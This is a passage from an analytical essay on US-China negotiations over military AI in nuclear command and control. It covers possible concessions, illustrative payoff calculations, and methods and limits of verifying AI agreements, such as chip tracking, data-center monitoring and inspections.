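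The H200 licenses tested how much Beijing wants the chips, but only indirectly whether it would make concessions to get them, because there is no public evidence that Washington asked for a commitment on AI in return. Nvidia had lobbied for the licenses for months. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, still defends such sales as a way to preserve American influence, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes selling China any powerful chips, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Neither argument concerns safety commitments. Still, a government that leaves most of the chips in a warehouse is unlikely to accept limits on its armed forces in exchange for more of them.

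Washington also showed in November how quickly it can withdraw such an offer. On November 16 it restricted China's use of rented chips in other countries, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connects the timing to a scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy. A week later, Washington blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the ten companies it had licensed to buy H200s. A consultant in Beijing quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) expects the Congress that takes office in January to push for even tighter limits. A Chinese negotiator who made a lasting commitment in exchange for licenses would be relying on Washington to keep issuing them.

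Chipmaking equipment would be a more tempting offer. China could use it to make its own chips, and Washington couldn't easily take back the knowledge gained. Stanciuc calls export controls the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, and the Americans kept both chips and equipment out of the September talks. But what makes equipment attractive to Beijing also makes it a bad trade for Washington, which would permanently give up its main technical advantage for a promise China could abandon at any time. Supporters of tighter controls would add that this concession would end the pressure they count on to bring China to negotiate.

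### No first use and mutual vulnerability

Beijing wants a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first because it fears an American first strike more than faulty software. In February 2024 it urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty among themselves, according to Asia Financial. For Washington, the main drawback would be harm to its alliances, including the one with Japan.

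There is little evidence that an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first would bring China to accept limits on AI. China and Russia exchanged that promise in 1994, and it did not lead to limits on either country's nuclear weapons. That is a weak test, because Russia was not the country China feared most. China also pressed the United States for the promise, but in 1998 it settled for an agreement between President Clinton and Jiang Zemin not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other. Nobody could check that agreement, and either side could have reversed it within minutes. Beijing evidently sees some value in American gestures even when they have no physical effect, but it gave little in return for that one.

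Washington could instead make a smaller concession by acknowledging mutual vulnerability. It would say publicly that China could retaliate after any American attack and that the United States will not try to change this. In 2012 a State Department advisory board recommended treating this vulnerability as a fact, but no administration has formally acknowledged it to Beijing. The statement would not change American forces or war plans, but allies might take it as a sign that Washington would hesitate to defend them. Trump has already accepted the Chinese phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and an acknowledgment would give it some nuclear meaning.

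If an American president acknowledged China's ability to retaliate while funding defenses against Chinese missiles, the acknowledgment would not sound sincere to Beijing.

### Missile defense and Taiwan

Limits on the US missile shield could reduce the number of warheads China thinks it needs. In the earlier illustration, China needed 600 warheads for 30 to get through after a first strike. If the United States had no defenses, China would need only 300. China would also have less reason to launch quickly, and so less reason to use software to speed up its commanders' decisions.

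The best precedent for trading limits on missile defense is from May 1972, when Washington and Moscow signed limits on missile defenses and on long-range missiles on the same day. Beijing will also remember that Washington left the missile-defense treaty 30 years later. Such limits would be a major concession today because Trump has made Golden Dome a priority, and its supporters want protection from Russia and North Korea too. Giving up Golden Dome for a pledge about AI would make little sense. Restraint on missile defense belongs in a larger nuclear agreement that also covers AI.

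Concessions on Taiwan are even less promising. In a joint communiqué in August 1982, Washington promised to gradually reduce arms sales to the island. Ten years later it sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and China stopped taking part in talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council on limiting arms exports. American law commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons, so Beijing has good reason to doubt a president who offers to stop the sales.

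NCAFP (2026), an American foreign-policy organization, thinks Trump probably sees Taiwan as a valuable bargaining chip with Xi, but considers his administration unlikely to meaningfully weaken security cooperation with the island. Restraint on arms sales to Taiwan might keep Beijing from suspending the AI dialogue as it did the nuclear talks in 2024. A short pledge doesn't seem to require such restraint, since Xi agreed to the one-sentence pledge in Lima four months after that suspension without any known American concession on arms sales.

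### Shared authorship and matching limits

Granting China equal status would be a much smaller concession for Washington. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has said China would not accept rules that the United States defines alone. Xi made a similar point at China's main AI conference in July, when he called for a "consensus-based global governance framework". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI.

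The events of late 2024 fit this view. China did not sign the Seoul document on military AI (Fortune, 2024), but two months later in Lima, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control. The Lima statement was also much narrower, so either the authorship or the wording could explain the difference. Washington could find out which by offering China the Seoul wording again as a joint statement by the two presidents. If Beijing still refused, its objection would be to the content.

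Washington would give up the advantage of writing the first draft. American officials would also have to accept some Chinese phrases, and critics at home would complain that they were helping Beijing shape global rules. That seems worth it for a statement of principle, unless the Chinese phrases made the limits too vague to apply.

Beijing also wants any limits to apply equally to American systems. Washington could begin with rules it already follows. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A mutual commitment to such rules would hardly change what American forces do today, but it would give China some protection against a future administration that wanted to drop them.

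Matching limits on the best military systems would be harder to agree on. Qi Haotian, the Peking University scholar who wrote on military AI for Xiao and colleagues, says neither country is likely to make concessions on its own initiative where it sees a military advantage. Equal limits would also affect the two sides differently. A ceiling on the computing power used for military AI might stop the United States from using its lead while leaving China room to grow, so Beijing should like the proposal and Washington would probably reject it.

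### Two plans for building on the human-control pledge

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes widening the Lima pledge to Britain, France and Russia and taking it to the UN. He would also extend human control to other strategic systems that help deter an attack, but leaves it to track two talks to define them.

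Including Britain, France and Russia in talks would give Beijing the kind of forum it likes, where it is one of five equals. China has signed general statements with this group before, including one in January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Future of Life Institute, an unofficial forum called the Normandy P5 Initiative has held four roundtables, which have gradually come to focus on technologies such as AI in nuclear command.

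The drawback for Washington is that Russia would have to agree to the wording. Moscow has objected to terms such as "meaningful human control", and the organizers of the Seoul summit did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine. Britain and France have already promised more than China has, so a common text might have to be weaker than their own policy. Wider membership also won't help if the talks turn to warhead numbers, since China has refused to join the United States and Russia in such talks.

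Sun's second suggestion is to deepen the pledge by looking for red lines at each step of a nuclear system. Experts would also break down possible conflicts step by step, and he wants the two sides to consider AI's benefits as well as its risks. SIPRI (2025) similarly calls for discussions to go beyond a "human in the loop" and settle how much control humans need to have.

Sun doesn't list any red lines, but a few are easy to imagine for the moment when satellite data indicate incoming missiles. Software could sort the data only if the duty officer also saw the original satellite and radar readings. It could present options to a leader but not rank them, and it could never send a launch order. The first rule would protect the kind of cross-check that Stanislav Petrov relied on in 1983. The Lima pledge guarantees at most the ban on software sending launch orders.

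Shortly before the May 2026 summit, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a more ambitious plan, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). In it, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, recommend that Trump reaffirm the pledge and have experts from both governments work out what it means in practice. They also want talks on conventional weapons, covering incidents such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target or an autonomous ship from one country colliding with a ship from the other. The two presidents could then update the principles in Washington's 2023 declaration on military AI, which 54 other countries support, and tell their armed forces to work out the details.

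The two plans differ on how fast to go. Sun advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", while Stokes and Remler want officials and officers to start on the details now. Since Sun favors cooperation more than many Chinese security scholars do, his caution suggests that Beijing would resist the American timetable. The Shenzhen understanding in November extended the subject to conventional weapons, as CNAS had proposed, but neither government has announced the expert talks that would settle what it means.

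Stokes and Remler expect critics to say that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, and they acknowledge that China complied poorly with its 2015 promise on hacking. They answer that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behavior without limiting American capabilities. That works for principles the Pentagon already follows, but Washington would still need a way to know whether China was following them too. They also argue that if China walked out of the talks, the United States would at least look responsible. That is a good reason to make the offer, but it isn't evidence that Beijing would accept.

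Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests a smaller first step that might be consistent with Sun's caution. One country would share its analysis of specific systems, particularly those involving AI, and the risks it saw in them, and the other could comment or correct mistakes. For example, an American officer could describe what the Pentagon believes Chinese early-warning software does, and the Chinese side could point out errors without handing over a document. But Washington would have to reveal some of what its intelligence agencies think they know, and China could mislead it by correcting only the mistakes that made China look bad.

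### What three texts would be worth to Beijing

Beijing might accept one text and refuse another because they differ in net benefit to China. That benefit is the value to China of American restraint, multiplied by the chance that the United States would comply, minus what China would lose by restraining itself. The numbers below are illustrative points on an arbitrary scale.

| Text | Cost of China's restraint | Value of American restraint | Chance the US complies | Value of signing and complying |
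|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI launch decisions | 1 | 20 | 90% | +17 |
| Ban on AI in early warning | 10 | 15 | 40% | −4 |
| Cap on military AI training | 40 | 50 | 30% | −25 |

China would give up almost nothing by signing the launch ban, because Xi doesn't want a machine to make launch decisions anyway. Suppose U.S. compliance is worth 20 points to China and signing means giving up one. The ban would then be worth signing even if Beijing saw only a 6 percent chance that the United States would comply. Skeptics would object that the United States would probably keep humans in charge without a pledge. If Beijing put the chance of that at 85 percent without the pledge and 90 percent with it, the pledge would add only 5 percent of 20, or one point, which just offsets what China gives up. Skeptics make a similar argument about Lima, that the pledge there added little.

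A ban on AI in early warning would hurt China more than the United States, because China is still building its warning system and AI could help it catch up. American restraint is also worth less to China than it seems, since AI might reduce American false alarms, which would benefit China. The United States would be unlikely to comply, because China couldn't see which programs an American warning center was running.

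The cap on training would restrict what the Chinese military most wants from AI. Yuan (2026) describes AI as leading the way in data processing, reconnaissance and unmanned combat, all of which are important to China's military modernization. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* explains that limits on conventional weapons are harder to agree on than a nuclear pledge because automation can bring a decisive battlefield advantage without necessarily having the same consequences as nuclear weapons. American restraint would also be very valuable to China, but Beijing would doubt it was real.

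Concessions can change some of these numbers. If missile-defense limits or a believable promise of no first use reduced China's need to launch quickly, Beijing's loss from giving up AI in early warning might fall from 10 points to 5. The ban would then be a net gain of one point for Beijing instead of a net loss of four. Shared authorship might reduce the political drawbacks of any text by a point or two, which could decide a close case but would hardly affect the cap.

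Matching limits affect how much American restraint is worth to Beijing. The cap's value of 50 points is based on it covering every American military program. If Washington exempted its classified programs, that value might fall to 20 and the total to minus 34. Adding Britain, France and Russia to the launch ban could raise its value a little, because it would then cover more of the world's nuclear weapons.

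Chips and restraint over Taiwan would be separate concessions, offered in return for China's signature. A concession worth five points would raise the early-warning ban's score to plus one but leave the cap's at minus 20. Chips might make the cap less attractive, because a military that can train larger models gives up more by agreeing not to train them. Concessions for signing also don't ensure compliance. Once China had the chips, it could secretly use AI in early warning and avoid the 10-point loss from complying.

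Washington has to do the same calculation. If it lost eight points in allied confidence by promising no first use and gained only five from Chinese restraint in early warning, it would be better off without the deal, however much Beijing liked it.

None of these offers lets Beijing check whether the United States is complying. The value of American restraint under the cap already assumes full compliance, so Washington can't raise it by promising more. If verification raised the chance of American compliance with the cap from 30 to 90 percent, the cap would be worth five points to China. The early-warning ban would be worth two points if verification raised the chance of compliance from 40 to 80 percent. But China would have to accept the same checks, and a secretive military would see inspection itself as a drawback. If Beijing subtracted six points from the value of each agreement for that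 reason, it would refuse both again.

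## What could be verified, and what inspection China would accept

A commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi have their governments work out how to verify the promise that humans will decide on nuclear use. Neither government has announced such work. Nobody can check the promise directly, even from inside a command post. Limits on very large AI models would be easier to check, because training them takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. China has also been more willing to admit inspectors to civilian sites than to anything connected with its nuclear forces.

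### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Satellites can count missile silos, and inspectors have been able to tell apart missiles that look alike. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to show that AI lacks a comparable test.

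*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) points out that adding AI to a weapon need not change anything an outsider can measure. It is even harder to establish how much the AI influenced a decision. Engineers can also remove a program before inspectors arrive and reinstall it after they leave. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem", in which the same hacking tool may sit on both civilian and military networks, and a drone with AI looks like a drone without it.

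Secrecy makes verification harder still. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that, in all arms control, the openness that proves a country is complying may also show a rival how to defeat it. An attacker who saw a description of how a missile warning reaches China's leaders would know which links to cut. Su and her co-authors consider the access needed to verify AI in nuclear systems "practically impossible", even between cooperative governments.

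### An inspector in a command post

If China let an American inspector into a nuclear command post, the best thing for her to look for would be a switch that someone has to turn before an order goes out. The switch is physical, so she could trace the wires on either side of it. If software cannot close the circuit, that post cannot currently launch anything without someone turning the switch.

She could not rule out that the order could also travel through another building, or through a system that leaders activate only in a crisis. She also could not tell whether the warning on the screen came from a neural network, or whether the officer would question it with eight minutes left. The rule governs a decision that no Chinese leader has made, so there is no past conduct to examine.

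The two countries would also have to agree on where an inspector should look. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that in China nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition covers a much wider set of infrastructure. The American network contains more than 200 programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). It already uses older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data. Experts at the federation's workshop knew of no official American standard for judging new uses of AI, so an inspector would have no agreed standard to apply even in the United States.

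### From published doctrine to inspection on site

The least intrusive check is to read what a government publishes. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests what a useful statement would contain: leaders must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to ignore it. Publishing this would reveal almost nothing about equipment, but outsiders would catch a breach only if later documents or budgets contradicted the statement. Both countries already publish nuclear doctrine, though China's latest white paper does not connect AI with nuclear command.

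The militaries could also describe their procedures to each other in private, including how they test AI for warning systems. The European Leadership Network recommends that each country conduct a fail-safe review, searching its own nuclear system for ways a launch could happen by mistake. The United States has already done one. Exchanging summaries might reveal an automatic step that one side considers harmless and the other considers a breach. It might also reveal response times and weak points, and a dishonest government could leave things out. No public record shows the American and Chinese militaries exchanging anything like this about nuclear warning.

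In a joint exercise, officers from both countries could work through a simulated false alarm. Each side would see whether the other's officers question a machine's warning or act on it. An enemy could exploit those habits, so each military would be tempted to send people who had rehearsed their answers. The exercise also would not reveal hidden programs. Unofficial groups have run such games, and Chinese ships joined American-led naval exercises off Hawaii in 2014 and 2016, but the two militaries have never announced a joint exercise on nuclear warning.

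If countries have a duty to report incidents, a failure to report one can be evidence of a violation. If American satellites saw a Chinese missile brigade suddenly disperse and China didn't explain why, Washington could ask about that specific event. A report reveals that something failed and roughly where, but not how the system works. Militaries have accepted notification more readily than other checks. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to tell each other about ballistic missile launches, and the American and Chinese defense ministries signed a memorandum in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities. Kahl proposes giving notice of AI exercises and then reporting the safety lessons from them.

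Each country could also build a mock command post, fill it with invented data and let the other's experts feed it false alarms. The experts could see whether an order ever goes out without a person involved and whether the officer can consult the original sensor readings. The host could keep real codes and sensor performance out of the demonstration. The visitors would catch a bad design only if the real system matched the mock-up, which they would have to take on trust. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists went further and measured real nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out monitoring equipment. The nearest Chinese precedent is the 1998 demonstration in Beijing, held with American laboratories, on guarding nuclear material.

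Technical proofs could partly replace that trust. Every program has a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single line. Experts from both countries could examine a program once, and a secure chip could later confirm that a machine was running the version with that fingerprint. For a small program that relays launch orders, mathematicians might prove that it never sends an order until it has received a certain code, but they could not prove that a person had entered the code.

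The chip would have to resist tampering by the government that owns the building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough. A proof about one program also provides no information about other machines. Researchers cannot yet produce evidence about a neural network's inner workings that all experts would accept. Neither military has agreed to such proofs. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed devices to answer yes-or-no questions about secret warhead parts without revealing their design, but the governments never put them into use.

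Inspectors at a working command post could detect a missing switch, but they would also learn the post's layout, staffing and communications links. This makes it the most dangerous check for the host. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, but their inspectors checked missiles, bombers and warheads, not command software. China has never opened its nuclear forces to foreign inspectors.

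### Counting chips and watching data centers

Verifying a cap on large military models, or a duty to test them before use, would require other methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. Either rule would do little to protect nuclear command, because software that filters warning data might need only a few chips, and a military could quickly copy a finished model to any base.

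Verification would start with chips. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centers, install cameras there and track new chips from the factory. A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States dominate production of the most advanced chips, which makes tracking practical outside China. Huawei relies increasingly on Chinese factories, so inspectors would need access to those too.

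Chips could also report where they are. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves the chip is near the server. A reply within four milliseconds puts it no more than about 400 kilometers away by cable. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways of checking a chip's location, user and purpose that governments could introduce in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods for American export controls but think they could also help monitor international agreements.

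Knowing where chips are does not show what they are being used for. Data centers already record power use and network traffic, and Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software trained on such records recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. The operators in that work were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work being done.

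Accounting for a data center's computing time would be harder to cheat. The data center would list every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both countries trust. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if verified jobs account for 7 million, only 200,000 remain for a secret job. But the two countries would first have to build computers that both trust to run each other's code, and nobody has done so.

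Chips that counted their own operations would give inspectors better figures. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to withstand tampering by a government. Tamper-resistant versions could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to switch off chips if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

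Hidden data centers are the largest gap in verification. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a program that searches satellite images for data centers. In a test, the program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a government conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They think about a million of the world's 20 million AI chips might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search.

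A high limit on training is much easier to police than a low one, because a hidden site would take far longer to reach it. Proposed bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 computing operations. At ordinary efficiency, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about a month but would need about eight years for 10^27. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous model, so a treaty would have to lower its limit over time. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together.

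### Ten weak checks

Baker and colleagues want to combine six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the network between them, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Several independent checks can be likely to catch a breach even if each one alone would probably miss it. For example, if each of ten independent checks had a 10 percent chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

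Now suppose that all ten checks rely on the host's own list of sites. Half the time, the host keeps the site of the breach off the list, and every check fails. The other half, each check has a 20 percent chance of catching the breach. Each check's overall chance is still 10 percent, but together the ten catch the breach only 45 percent of the time, and even a hundred could not do better than 50 percent. If all ten read the same falsified log, they succeed or fail together, and their combined chance falls to 10 percent.

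Independent checks can also be concentrated in the wrong places. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If nine checks cover declared data centers and one looks for hidden ones, a government that builds a hidden data center has a 10 percent chance of being caught.

Every extra check also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks will produce at least one 18 percent of the time when nothing is wrong. An inspector who had put the chance of cheating at 10 percent should raise it to only about 28 percent after an alarm. She would need a second, closer inspection, which is what a secretive host most wants to avoid.

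### What China has let inspectors see

China has accepted more foreign inspections than its reputation suggests. The 701 inspections it has received under the chemical weapons treaty were mostly at industrial plants and at sites with weapons that Japan abandoned in the Second World War. Since the late 1980s China has also offered some civilian nuclear sites for IAEA inspection, from a list that it draws up itself. The most relevant case is a less well-known 1997 agreement in which China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan limited their forces within 100 kilometers of their shared borders and accepted mutual inspections. Under that agreement, China has let foreigners check parts of its army.

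The border treaty covered conventional forces, and its rules applied to both sides. China has been warier of inspections that a rival could trigger, as it showed in the test-ban talks. It has also become less open in some areas. For example, it used to send the IAEA a yearly statement of its civilian plutonium but has not filed one since 2017.

Chinese experts who favor talks on military AI want evidence of compliance but have not asked for inspectors. Sun Chenghao writes that human control "must be demonstrable", and he suggests keeping logs of AI errors, giving advance notice of deployments and reporting after operations. Such logs would help an inspector, though Sun does not propose handing them over. Xiao Qian wants each country to mark out the areas that are too sensitive for cooperation and start with others, such as safety principles. Nuclear command would surely be among the sensitive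 areas. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar cited by Su and colleagues, worries that leaders will doubt opaque AI in nuclear control systems during an emergency. This concern gives China a good reason to test its own systems, but it does not give China a reason to show them to Americans.

Beijing would probably reject chips that report their location to an American company or agency. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, after American lawmakers had proposed compulsory location tracking. China would more easily accept monitoring devices vetted by engineers from both countries, or inspectors from an international body. It might admit the inspectors to large commercial data centers if they also visited American ones.

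Washington might then be the one to refuse, because the leading American laboratories have more to lose from a leak. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that governments would tolerate less cost and intrusion in checks on AI than in checks on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. It said this could change as the dangers grew.

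### Is a pledge worth having if nobody can check it?

McGuire approves of the nuclear pledge although he thinks nobody could verify an AI agreement with China. These views are consistent if the need for verification depends on how much a government would gain by cheating.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, is the best evidence that unverified promises are worthless. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States had already given up its own program, partly because it saw little military use for such weapons. Each government acted on its own view of the weapons' value, and the treaty mainly helped Moscow hide its program. Some experts quoted by Su and colleagues say that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to back them up.

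Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful. They find that countries keep agreements mainly because they fear a rival will respond in kind if they break them, and that it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions require no formal inspections. In the fall of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Neither wanted those weapons scattered while the Soviet Union was falling apart. Both countries carried out most of their promises, although Washington later accused Russia of not finishing.

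Fear of a response does less to deter breaches in nuclear command, because a government cannot respond to a breach it does not see. The human-control pledge can survive without checks because neither leader wants a machine to make launch decisions. It still offers some reassurance to a rival who might otherwise assume the worst.

A ban on software that speeds up retaliation is less secure. Suppose, for illustration, that each country scores 10 if both hold back and 4 if both automate. A country that automates alone scores 8, and one that holds back alone scores 0. Holding back then makes sense only for a government that sees at least a two-in-three chance that its rival is doing the same. Even weak checks are worth having in this case. If a promise raised Beijing's estimate of that chance from 50 to 60 percent, an exchange of procedures or a demonstration on a mock-up might raise it to two-thirds.

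If automating alone scored 12 instead of 8, each country would do better to automate regardless of what its rival did. A promise not to automate would then change nothing unless violations were likely to be detected and the penalty was severe. Limits on the most capable military models probably fit this case, so the skeptics are probably right about them, though the defenders are right about launch decisions. AI in early warning and rapid retaliation could fit either case, depending on how confident each government is that it could still strike back after an attack.
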